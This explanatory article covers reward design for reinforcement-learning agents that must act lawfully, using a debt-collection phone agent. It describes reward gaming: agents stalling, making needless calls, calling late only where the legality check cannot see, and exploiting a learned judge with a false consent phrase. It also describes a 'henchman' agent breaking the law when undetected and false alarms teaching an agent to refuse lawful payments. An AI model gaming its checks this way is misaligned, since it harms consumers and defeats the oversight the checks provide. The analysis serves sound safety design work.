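# Learning legal compliance with reinforcement learning: how to design rewards for agents that must act lawfully

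## Reinforcement learning and the idea of a law-abiding agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many thousands of repetitions, training makes the agent more likely to choose the actions that brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go better than any human, and AI companies use it to train language models.

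Reinforcement learning trains an agent only to increase its reward. An agent rewarded for collecting money learns to collect money, and if threats at midnight bring in money, it learns to make them, even if nobody intended this. One remedy is to write the law into the reward, by adding reward for lawful conduct or subtracting it for unlawful conduct. How well this works depends heavily on how much reward the agent gets for doing nothing, though that detail looks trivial at first.

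### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a company trains an agent to collect overdue debts by phone. The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, a model of choosing step by step under uncertainty. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, a position paper on training agents for regulated settings, uses the standard version, which has these parts:

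- a set S of states: for the debt collector, the amount owed, the hour at the consumer's home, and so on;
- a probability distribution over the states in which an episode can start;
- a set A of actions, such as calling, sending a letter or waiting;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for instance the chance that the consumer picks up;
- a reward function R(s, a), here perhaps the dollars collected minus the cost of the call;
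- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward counts for less.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π. A policy may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

π* = arg max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

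The goal is to find the policy that earns the largest total discounted reward over an episode, on average, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ strongly affects how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 35; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

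Many learning methods work through value functions. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), counts what the action brings at once and what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

An agent that has learned these values picks the action with the highest Q, so a legal reward affects its choice only by changing which action that is. If calling at ten at night has a value of 12 and waiting until morning has a value of 10, the agent calls. A penalty of 3 on the late call lowers its value to 9, so the agent waits. A penalty of 1 would lower it only to 11, and the agent would still call.

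Law fits this model awkwardly in one respect, because the standard policy depends only on the present state, whereas most of the laws that Ashton examined concern sequences of states and actions. Whether an eighth call this week is lawful depends on the previous seven, so the agent cannot learn to tell lawful calls from unlawful ones without information about those earlier calls. Either the policy must take the whole history as its input, or the designer must add the relevant facts to the state, such as a count of recent calls, the date of the last conversation, and whether the consumer has consented to late calls. Ashton notes that adding facts becomes inefficient when there are many rules, because the number of states grows. Five extra yes-or-no facts can multiply that number by 32.

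### Why build obedience in

Companies have a reason to keep their software lawful, because courts can make them pay for the harm it does. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues doubt that this reason is strong enough. They consider AI agents that are more capable than a phone collector and could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They propose that the law place duties directly on such agents and, above all where the stakes are high, require developers to design them to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. They call such an agent a law-following AI.

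The opposite of a law-abiding agent has been called an AI henchman. A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, and obeys the law only when doing so serves the principal's interests. It will often behave lawfully, because a lawsuit would hurt its principal, and it will be especially careful to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace. But it will break the law when it calculates that the principal will profit and get away with it. Liability can therefore restrain a henchman only to the extent that someone is likely to catch the breach and make the principal pay.

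When the principal is a government, the threat of legal liability often doesn't reach very far. O'Keefe and colleagues point to immunity doctrines, which shield officials and the state from many suits. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, lists more obstacles: governments indemnify their employees, a pardon can end a criminal case, plaintiffs have fewer resources than the state, and damages come from public funds rather than from the officials in charge. Human officials still have reasons to obey the law, because they fear prison and disgrace and many have a conscience. A software agent that merely does what its principal intends has none of these reasons by default.

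The argument is weaker for private companies. Some participants at the workshop thought courts could give companies enough of an incentive by adapting the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. Others were sceptical because insurers will end up paying many of the claims, and insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, a comparable field. Few participants disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human agents. A private debt collector is therefore not the most urgent case for law-following design, but it is convenient to study because its rules are short and fairly precise.

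The henchman should worry anyone who trains agents with rewards, because an agent that maximises reward weighs a penalty against the gain from a violation. If a violation brings more reward than the penalty removes, or if the training system fails to detect it, training favours the violation. Putting the law into the reward does not by itself produce an agent that follows the law for reasons other than the henchman's.

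An agent might also obey the law too strictly. Automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, and people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. The Lawfare report cites a Zurich speed camera that was scrapped after issuing millions in fines. Another example is European data protection law. If automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement across the internet, rules that authorities rarely apply would be enforced, perhaps much more strictly than legislators intended. The report tentatively concludes that, for many laws, agents should probably not obey perfectly.

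A penalty applied at every step of training comes close to perfect enforcement. It penalizes the agent even for a call at two minutes past nine, a lapse that might have no consequences for a human collector. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for compliance that strict. They care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and are open to letting an agent run some legal risk.

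A designer who writes a legal reward chooses, knowingly or not, whose jurisdiction applies, which areas of law count, which method of interpretation to use, how much assurance of compliance to demand, and how to enforce it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out these choices in a survey of research on building AI systems around law. It argues that law should serve as a lower bound on conduct, to which other ethical and safety requirements can be added.

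### Kinds of norm, and the rules for a debt collector

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits conduct. An obligation requires the agent to do something, often by a deadline, and a prohibition requires it not to do something. The two are logically interchangeable, since forbidding an act is the same as obliging the agent to refrain from it. The difference is large for a learning agent, however, because an agent that does nothing complies with every prohibition on acting but violates every obligation to act as soon as the deadline passes.

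It is less obvious how to represent permissions in a reward. In the weak sense, anything that no rule forbids is permitted. In the strong sense, a permission lifts a prohibition that would otherwise apply, as when a consumer consents to late calls. Nobody can violate a permission, so it affects the reward only by switching off another rule's penalty. Nearly all real norms are also conditional, meaning that they apply only in certain circumstances, such as at a particular hour or after an earlier event.

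Ashton also distinguishes laws by their content. A speed limit restricts a state of the world. Other laws forbid causing a state. For example, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but a market may become disorderly through no fault of the algorithm. Careless driving is an offence of conduct, whether or not it has lasting effects. Attempts are punishable even when the harm doesn't occur, and some offences depend on intent, such as placing market orders with a plan to cancel them.

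United States debt collection law contains most of the basic kinds of legal rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act through a set of rules called Regulation F. The example here applies these real rules to an imaginary phone agent. The rules bind the "debt collector", which the Act defines as a person, so in practice the company is responsible for what its software does. To get around this when designing an agent, Kolt and colleagues describe holding the system to the rules that would apply if it were human.

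**Calling hours.** The Federal Trade Commission's text of the *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* forbids a collector to contact consumers at a time it knows or should know to be inconvenient. Unless it knows otherwise, the collector must assume that convenient hours run from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. at the consumer's location, so a 7 p.m. call from California reaches New York an hour too late. The prohibition does not apply if the consumer has given prior consent directly to the collector or a court has given express permission. Regulation F keeps these hours and exceptions. Its text, in *Communications in connection with debt collection* on the eCFR (the continuously updated but unofficial online Code of Federal Regulations), also covers attempts to communicate, so an unanswered late call is a breach too. The consumer must give consent during a communication that does not itself break the rules,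 so an agent cannot call at 11 p.m. to ask for permission to call at that hour.

Within five days of the initial communication, the collector must send the consumer a written notice stating the amount of the debt, the creditor's name and the consumer's right to dispute the debt. This is a conditional obligation with a deadline. The eCFR's *Notice for validation of debts* defines the initial communication as the first time the collector conveys information about the debt to the consumer, so an unanswered call does not trigger the obligation. The collector need not send a separate notice if it gave the information in the initial communication, which Regulation F lets it do orally. The obligation also lapses if the consumer pays before the notice is due.

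The rules that apply after the notice show how one norm can activate or suspend others. The consumer has thirty days to dispute the debt. The Act expressly permits the collector to keep collecting during that time, which is a permission in the strong sense. If the consumer disputes the debt in writing, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent verification.

**Call frequency.** The Act forbids a collector to make a phone ring repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". An agent would struggle to measure intent, but Regulation F sets numerical limits. According to the CFPB's *Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to violate the law if it calls a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, or calls again within seven days of speaking with that person about the debt. The day of the conversation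 counts as the first of the seven, so after a conversation on Friday, August 14, the collector may call again on Friday, August 21. Some calls, such as those the consumer has consented to, do not count towards the limits.

These limits create presumptions that evidence can overturn in either direction. A collector that calls once on Wednesday and six times on Friday has stayed within the limit, but six calls in one day may show an intent to harass. A collector that calls straight back because the line dropped during settlement talks has exceeded the limit, but the reason for the call may excuse it. The CFPB commentary also gives an example in which seven unanswered calls are within the limit but probably become harassment once the collector adds a stream of unsolicited emails. A program that counts to seven therefore only roughly approximates the rule, and will sometimes permit unlawful calls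 and block lawful ones.

The eCFR pages cited here show the regulations as of July 2026. The agenda the Bureau published that month includes a plan to reconsider which larger collectors it supervises, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). The agenda lists no change to the rules on hours, notices or call frequency.

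### The simplest legal reward

The company wants the agent to collect money, and it already has a task reward for that. The most direct way to add the law is a second term:

R(h, a) = task reward + L(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and L is +1 if the agent acts lawfully, −1 if its action breaks a norm, and 0 if it does nothing. The +1 is a compliance reward and the −1 a violation penalty. A component called the legality check determines which of them applies. We assume for now that it never errs.

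In episodes of fixed length, rewards of +1 for lawful action, 0 for inaction and −1 for a violation are equivalent to 0, −1 and −2, because subtracting 1 at every step lowers every policy's total by the same amount and so preserves their ranking. Rewarding each lawful call therefore amounts to penalizing each step of inaction. A legal reward meant to restrain the agent gives it a new reason to phone people, which can lead to needless acts. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the equivalence no longer holds, and the agent may also gain by prolonging the episode.

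The designer could also give +1 for inaction, because waiting is usually lawful. By the same arithmetic, rewards of +1 for lawful action, +1 for inaction and −1 for a violation are equivalent to 0, 0 and −2, which is a pure penalty for violations. An agent that never picks up the phone then gets a perfect legal score, so it can learn to do nothing.

No fixed number between these two works, because the legal status of inaction depends on the circumstances. At ten at night, without the debtor's consent, the law requires the debt collector to stay silent. On a Tuesday afternoon, silence is lawful but collects nothing. Silence becomes a breach in the last hour of the fifth day after first contact if the collector has not sent the notice and the debt is still unpaid.

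## How a training system decides whether an action was legal

The debt collector's rewards in the last section depended on a legality check that was always correct. Real checks are sometimes wrong, and some laws are much harder to check than others. A check is a function that takes information about the agent's conduct and returns "legal" or "illegal". Ashton calls it an arbiter function, and sorts laws into types partly to show how much information the function needs. Checking a speed limit requires the speed and the road, while checking for some kinds of market manipulation requires information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

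### What the check must know

To check compliance with a law that restricts a state of the world, such as a speed limit, the system needs only the present state, but in enough detail to cover the exceptions. For example, a solid line in the middle of the road generally rules out overtaking, but overtaking may be lawful if a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. To block violations in advance, rather than only penalise them afterwards, the system must also predict what each action will lead to.

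Where the law forbids causing a particular state, as the UK rule on disorderly markets does, the check must establish both that the market became disorderly and that the agent's orders foreseeably caused this. A designer can test for causation by removing the agent's orders from a causal model of the market and checking whether the disorder remains. This test fails when two algorithms each sold enough to start a crash alone, because the crash remains when either one is removed. More elaborate definitions of causation exist for such cases. A designer could instead penalise the agent whenever the market is disorderly, without testing for causation, but the agent would then receive penalties it could not have avoided and learn less efficiently.

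A training system needs a record of the agent's actions to check compliance with laws against sequences of acts, such as careless driving or making an eighth call in a week. Some offences, such as causing death by careless driving, also depend on the result of the sequence, so the system needs a causal model as well.

Inchoate offences, such as attempt, conspiracy and soliciting someone else to commit a felony, are punishable even if the intended crime is never completed. Harm may never occur, so the training system must predict what the conduct would have led to. This requires both a model of the environment and the agent's policy, because the same first step can be innocent or criminal depending on what the agent would do next. Unlike a court, a training system has access to the agent's policy and can run it many times in simulation.

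Intent is the hardest thing for a training system to judge. Traders who place orders they plan to cancel, a practice called spoofing, typically want to give other traders a false impression of demand. Honest traders cancel orders too, so the record of two traders' actions may be identical when only one of them is spoofing. Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. For a reinforcement learner, the value function is evidence of desire. If a trading agent assigns a high value to states in which it moved the price with a large order and then cancelled the order, and a low value to states in which somebody accepted the order, that looks a lot like spoofing.

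Criminal law also recognises weaker mental states, such as recklessness and negligence, which depend largely on whether the outcome was foreseeable. A subjective test of foreseeability concerns what the defendant actually foresaw. It is unclear how to apply this to an agent that learned the values of actions without learning to predict their outcomes. An objective test concerns what an outside judge would have foreseen, so it works for any agent. Under this test, an agent also can't escape liability just because its model of the world was wrong. Lawyers have deliberately not defined intent precisely, so a programmer's definition may differ from what a court would accept.

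The checks that researchers have built for learning agents mostly cover restricted states and sequences of acts, which a program can identify from a record. There are four main ways to build such a check.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences. It adds operators to ordinary logic, namely ◦ ("at the next step"), U ("until"), ◇ ("at some step") and □ ("at every step"). Training episodes end, so researchers often use linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). A trace is the list of what was true at each step of the episode.

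Take the rule that a collector who has spoken with a consumer about a debt may not call about it again within seven days. Suppose each event is one step, including each midnight, and the designer supplies three labels:

- *call*: the agent places a call about the debt, other than one the consumer has consented to;
- *talk*: the call leads to a conversation about the debt;
- *over*: true at the midnight that ends the seven-day period.

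The agent has broken the rule if its history satisfies this formula:

◇( talk ∧ ◦( ¬over U call ) )

In words, there was a conversation at some step, and afterwards another call came before the period was over.

As De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, explain, every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine with a fixed list of states, which reads the labels one step at a time and moves from state to state. The automaton for the seven-day rule needs three states:

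- **Free.** It starts here, and moves to *waiting* when *talk* is true.
- **Waiting.** It returns to *free* when *over* is true, and moves to *breach* when *call* is true.
- **Breach.** The history now satisfies the formula, and the agent receives the violation penalty.

Suppose the agent has a conversation with the consumer on Friday, August 14. The automaton moves to *waiting*. A letter on Monday doesn't change its state, but a call on Wednesday moves it to *breach*, even if nobody answers. If the agent makes no calls through Thursday, August 20, the automaton returns to *free* at the end of that day, and a call on Friday, August 21 brings no penalty.

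The training system then adds the automaton's state to the agent's own. The agent no longer observes only "Wednesday, 2 p.m., $400 owed" but also "waiting", so it can learn one value for calling when free and another for calling while waiting. With m rules, the enlarged set of states is

S′ = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ × S

where Qᵢ is the set of states of the i-th automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues build on an earlier proof that the best policy for this enlarged problem corresponds to the best policy for the original one, in which rewards depended on the whole history. Ordinary learning methods therefore still work.

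The restraining bolt is a method that gives an agent extra reward when its history satisfies chosen formulas. In one example, a robot serves guests at a party, and the formulas require exactly one drink and one snack per guest, and no alcohol for minors. Only the bolt has information about the guests' ages and what they have already received. The robot learns from the extra rewards and the state of the automaton that tracks the formulas. An authority could therefore write and run a check without knowing how the agent represents the world.

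The original bolt had two problems when applied to law. First, its automata read only the state of the world, but legal norms often forbid an act regardless of the state it leads to. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, let the automata read the agent's actions as well. Second, a formula beginning with "at some step" stays true forever once it is true, so the automaton for the seven-day rule can never leave *breach*. The agent would then be penalised for Wednesday's call at every later step, and a second illegal call on Thursday would not change the penalty. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, reset the automaton after each violation. For a duty that lasts over a period, they return it to the state it was in before the breach. Here that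 state is *waiting*, so Thursday's call counts as a new violation.

Once the automaton exists, each verdict takes only a table lookup, but the automaton can need many states. To enforce the limit of seven calls within seven consecutive days, it must track how many calls the agent made on each of the last seven days, because calls drop out of the window one day at a time. There are 3,432 ways to spread up to seven calls over seven days, so the automaton needs 3,432 states for a single debt. A designer would probably give the agent the daily counts as ordinary numbers instead and use a neural network to generalise across them.

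The labels are the larger weakness, because a wrong label produces a wrong verdict even when the automaton is flawless. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that most work in this area assumes that somebody has supplied the formula and that the agent's system can observe whether each label is true. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest leaving the labels to a separate technique, such as software that recognises objects in images. For the phone agent, whether *talk* is true depends on whether the person who answered was the consumer or her brother, and on whether "I got your letter, I'm driving" counts as a conversation about the debt.

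Temporal logic describes what happens and cannot express what ought to happen. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes it as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal and ethical norms. In practice, the designer works out by hand how the rules interact and which histories would break the law, then writes formulas for those histories. The designer does this legal reasoning before the automaton reads any labels.

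### Asking a theorem prover

The normative supervisor leaves more of that reasoning to a program. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. When it eats a special power pellet the ghosts become "scared", and for a while the agent can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers imposed a "vegan" norm that prohibits eating ghosts. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

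1. It translates the situation into a list of facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether a ghost is scared.
2. It adds rules about what counts as what. The agent has no action called "eat a ghost", only moves in four directions and stopping. One rule is therefore that moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within reach of the cell to the north.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts, works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
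4. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest value from those that remain.

The rules in step 2 are called constitutive norms, and much of law consists of them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a small example in which one norm requires any fence to be white and another establishes that a red fence is not white. Both norms are needed to make a state labelled "fence" and "red fence" a violation.

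The prover uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means it deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means new facts can overturn a conclusion. The prover concludes that an act is forbidden only if a rule against it applies in the situation and every opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

The calling-hours rule fits this pattern well. Suppose the norm base, the list of norms that the prover works from, has these two entries:

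- late ⇒ obligatory not to call
- consent ⇝ may call

The double arrow marks a rule that normally holds. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which proves nothing by itself but blocks the opposite conclusion. At 9:40 p.m. with no consent on file, only the first rule applies, and the prover derives that the call is forbidden. If the consumer has consented, the defeater also applies and blocks that conclusion, so the call remains allowed. If a court then bars the company from calling this consumer at all, the designer can restore the prohibition by adding a third rule ranked above the defeater. The first two rules stay the same, whereas with automata the designer would have to rewrite the formula.

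When every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one to find the least bad. It runs the prover again for each action, assuming that the action is obligatory, and subtracts the number of norms defeated from the number applied. It then selects the action with the highest score. This measure is crude because it gives every norm the same weight, so failing to send a notice on time would be as bad as threatening the consumer.

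In 1,000 games without the supervisor, an agent trained to maximise its score ate an average of 0.87 ghosts of each colour per game. With the supervisor, it ate about 0.02 of each per game, or roughly 43 ghosts in all, and won as often as before (about 91% of games). Almost all the remaining violations happened when the agent was trapped between two scared ghosts and had no compliant move. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes an earlier test of 100 games in which the agent ate no ghosts. The two tests aren't strictly comparable because the agents had different amounts of training, but a clean record over 100 games was clearly weak evidence that violations would not occur.

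The supervisor also made errors, even in this very simple world. It treated a move as eating a ghost whenever the ghost could end up in the same cell, so it blocked some harmless moves. It also missed a violation in a variant where only blue ghosts were off limits. The agent and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet in the same turn. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, but it was by the time they collided, and the agent ate it. No norm in the list covered this. The supervisor logged the facts and conclusions in such cases, so the researchers could find the cause and write a new norm to prevent it.

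On a laptop, with rarely more than 50 rules, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, and the search for a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter during a game, but they add up during training, where the supervisor's verdicts can also serve as penalties. A million steps at 1.1 milliseconds take 18 minutes, and a million searches for a lesser evil would take more than 12 hours. In their 2024 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues write that using the prover in training requires a lot of computation and neglects temporal norms. The supervisor evaluates only the current situation, so the designer must add facts about the past, such as "spoke with the consumer four days ago".

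### Fixed rule engines

A company building a phone agent today would probably use neither logic and instead write ordinary code that tests each action against a list of conditions. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes such an engine for agents that make calls on a customer's behalf. At each step, the engine reads the situation and the agent's chosen action. If the action breaks a rule, the training system attaches a penalty to that action rather than to the whole episode. The intended rules include keeping to business hours, not repeatedly calling someone who doesn't respond, and completing a bank's authentication before going further. The experiments used stand-ins for phone calls, such as simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, because nobody can repeat thousands of real calls under controlled conditions.

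Li and Shi argue that such environments are much better at detecting bad moves than at confirming progress. A clock is enough to check whether a call came too late, but no check that simple can show whether the call brought a billing dispute closer to a settlement. This is a good argument for checking prohibitions with fixed rules, at least where the law itself sets limits by time or number. It is a weaker argument for using fixed rules to check whether the agent did something well enough, such as explaining a consumer's rights clearly.

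Somebody still has to translate the law into code, and translation introduces errors. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a check that a separate program compiled from short written security policies. The check covered simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. Each rule specifies the actions it covers, a condition and the policy sentence it enforces. For example, one banking rule forbids payments to a recipient whom the user has not named and who is not in the account records. The check always gives the same verdict for the same input, and every refusal identifies the rule responsible.

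Even so, the check was often wrong. Of 570 training runs in which the agent completed its task, it found violations in 71. In 26 of those, the user had asked for the forbidden action. The check also made the opposite error, allowing a payment requested by an attacker if the attacker's account already appeared in the user's payment history.

In the banking tasks, the false alarms taught the agent to avoid paying people, when the policy only required it to avoid paying the wrong people. The check had rejected the only successful payments in the training runs, so the agent never saw a payment that counted as lawful. After training, its permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Yu recommends a test that takes little work: before training, run the untrained agent's past conduct through the check and see whether it rejects anything that the tasks require. This would have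 caught the false alarms, but it can't reveal violations that the check misses, because those produce no rejections to inspect.

### Learning from decided cases

Many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that no list of conditions settles in advance what they cover. "Reasonable" is the standard example, and others from debt collection law are "inconvenient", "annoy" and "harass". Courts work out what such words mean case by case, so it is natural to let a model learn them from cases too.

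John Nay, a researcher in legal informatics, has proposed drawing reward data from court opinions. An opinion usually describes the circumstances, what somebody did and whether the court found it lawful. These correspond to a state, an action and a value, which is what a reward model needs. After training on many such triples, the model could estimate how a court would judge conduct that no court has seen, and the training system could use the estimate as a reward. A cheaper variant is to give a language model the statute and a transcript of the agent's calls and ask it for a verdict. (Training a language model's own conduct on legal cases is a different use of the same material.)

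A model of this kind could use facts that a call counter ignores. For example, the fourth call of the week may have come an hour after the consumer said her father had died, or the agent may have called back only because the line had dropped. The model could also return a probability of harassment. If that probability is 30%, the designer can apply 30% of the penalty, whereas a fixed rule would have to apply all or none of it.

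Court opinions are an unrepresentative sample of conduct, however. People sue over calls that upset them, so millions of ordinary lawful calls never appear in the case law, and a model trained on it may be least reliable on the calls an agent makes most often. The outcome of a case also does not prove whether the defendant acted lawfully, because courts dismiss claims for missed deadlines and other procedural reasons. Judges write up the facts knowing how the case ended, so a model may learn to rely on the judge's wording, which a raw call transcript doesn't contain. Opinions can also be out of date. For example, a case decided before Regulation F took effect is no guide to its numerical call limits.

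Li and Shi warn that if a learned judge decides whether conduct was compliant, the agent will just game the judge instead. The problem grows with training, because the agent tries many kinds of conduct and training reinforces whatever the judge scores well, even when the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge tends to find consent whenever the agent opens with "I'm calling back as you asked". The agent may eventually try that sentence, and training will then teach it to use the sentence on everyone. A judge that is right about 95% of ordinary calls may be right far less often about the calls of an agent trained against it. Agents can exploit fixed rules too, but an engineer can find the gap in those rules by reading the code.

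### Choosing a check

Automata and rule engines need almost no computation per verdict. A theorem prover takes milliseconds, and a large language model usually takes longer and costs more. Someone has to write every formula and every line of a rule engine, and do it again when the law changes. A learned judge can cover a whole area of law at once, including rules no programmer thought of, but nobody can be sure which rules it has learned.

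The theorem prover is most useful when norms conflict or have many exceptions, and the automaton when the order of events matters. Neither helps much with words whose boundaries are unclear, such as "harassment". Someone must still decide what counts as harassment before the prover can derive anything from it, and someone must decide when the automaton's labels are true. Of the four methods, only the learned judge makes such decisions itself, and its mistakes are the hardest to find.

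Combining these methods seems sensible for the debt collector. Fixed rules or automata can check calling hours, call frequency and the deadline for the notice. A learned judge can review finished conversations for harassment, and lawyers can check a sample of its verdicts, drawn partly from the conversations it scored best, where the agent is most likely to have exploited the judge's errors. The combined check will still make mistakes, so the designer needs to know how they change the agent's incentives.

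### How errors change the penalty

If the check detects a fraction d of all violations and the penalty is P, the agent loses an average of d × P per violation. A check that misses half of the violations therefore halves the average penalty.

In the last section's example, a late call was worth 12 and waiting was worth 10, so a penalty of 3 deterred the late call. If the check misses half of all late calls, the expected penalty is only 1.5. The late call is then worth 10.5, so the agent makes it. The agent gains 2 by calling late, so the penalty must exceed 2/d to deter it, where d is the fraction of late calls the check catches. The penalty must be more than 4 if the check catches half of all late calls, and more than 20 if it catches a tenth.

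Raising the penalty is an easy remedy, but it increases the loss from each false alarm. Suppose a lawful afternoon call earns a reward of 11 and not calling earns 10. If the penalty is 21 and the check wrongly flags one lawful call in ten, the average reward for a lawful call falls by 2.1 to 8.9, so the agent stops calling in the afternoon too.

Both conditions can be put together. Let g be the gain from the violation, b the benefit of the lawful act over doing nothing, and f the rate of false alarms. The penalty deters the violation if P > g/d, and it leaves the lawful act worthwhile if P < b/f. Some penalty satisfies both only if

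f/d < b/g

With a gain of 2 from the late call and a benefit of 1 from the afternoon call, the false-alarm rate must be less than half the detection rate. Otherwise, no penalty will work, and the designer has to improve the check.

These calculations assume that the check misses violations at random, which is often false. A check might infer the consumer's local time from the area code of the phone number. It would catch every late call to people who still live where they got their number, and none to people who have moved from California to New York. If half of all late calls go to people who have moved, the check misses half of all violations, as before. An agent that can't tell the two groups apart faces, on average, half the penalty for each late call, so a penalty above 4 deters it.

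But if the agent's state includes the consumer's mailing address, the agent can learn to call at ten at night only when the address and the area code don't match. Its expected penalty for those calls is zero whether the designer sets the penalty at 4 or at 4,000. The designer can remove the incentive only by giving the legality check access to the address too.

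## Why rewarding lawful conduct leads to needless acts or stalling

Even if the legality check never makes a mistake, compliance rewards can teach the agent unwanted behavior, because it earns more the longer its lawful conduct goes on. In the debt collector's scheme of +1, 0 and −1, only lawful acts earn +1, so the agent performs more acts than the job requires. If every lawful step earns +1, including steps on which the agent does nothing, the agent can keep earning rewards by doing nothing and never finishing the job.

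### Paying for lawful acts

An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive is. The agent makes one call per step, each lawful call earns +1, and the discount factor is 0.9. On its third call the agent could settle the debt, which would end the episode. If it settles, its compliance rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it avoids settling and goes on calling for ever, they add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A bonus B for settling would arrive with the third call and so count for 0.81B. Settling is the better policy only if

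2.71 + 0.81B > 10

so the bonus must exceed 9.

The threshold is the same on every call. Whenever the agent could settle, the future calls it would give up are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the bonus B must exceed 9. In general, B must exceed γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. If the bonus depends on the amount recovered, the agent settles the large debts and keeps calling about the small ones.

Regulation F's limit of seven calls in seven days would prevent endless calling, but an agent rewarded for each lawful call would learn to make all seven every week. It would also learn to call when nobody is likely to answer, because a conversation rules out further calls for a week and the agent would miss several rewards. Rewarding compliance would therefore produce the pointless calls that the rule exists to protect consumers from.

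The incentive remains even if the agent can earn the reward only on every other step. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show this in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* for agents that learn by copying an expert. They assume a perfect judge, which gives a reward R for each action the expert would have taken and 0 for any other. The agent can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Finishing would earn one more R, while alternating earns a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²), which is larger whenever γ is above about 0.618. This total is 4.7R at γ = 0.9 and about 50R at γ = 0.99. In the researchers' tests on small grid-world games, agents whose rewards were always positive failed to complete their tasks.

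Similar faults occur where no law is involved. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, describes an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot that is rewarded for reaching the ball and may touch it repeatedly instead of scoring.

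### Paying when no norm applies

A designer could remove the incentive for needless calls by rewarding lawful waiting as much as calling. But the agent would still gain by making the episode last longer, and could now do so just by waiting. Prolonging an episode to keep collecting compliance rewards instead of finishing the task is called stalling.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), another paper on agents that copy experts, describes an always-positive reward as an implicit survival bonus. The agent gains by prolonging the episode, however the judge rates its conduct. Where survival is the goal, as in walking without falling over, this bonus can teach good behaviour by itself. An always-positive reward for lawful conduct could therefore do well in such a test and still cause stalling in a task that has to end.

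Few designers would deliberately pay an agent for idleness, but they can easily do it by accident when they translate a conditional rule into logic. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers who developed the normative restraining bolt, uses a traffic rule as its example: if pedestrians are present at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop. As a temporal formula, this is

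□( pedestrians → stop )

In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A rule about what a car must do when pedestrians are present therefore holds whenever there are none, whether the car stops, drives on or stays parked all day. A system that gives a reward whenever the rule holds will reward the car at every step on an empty street.

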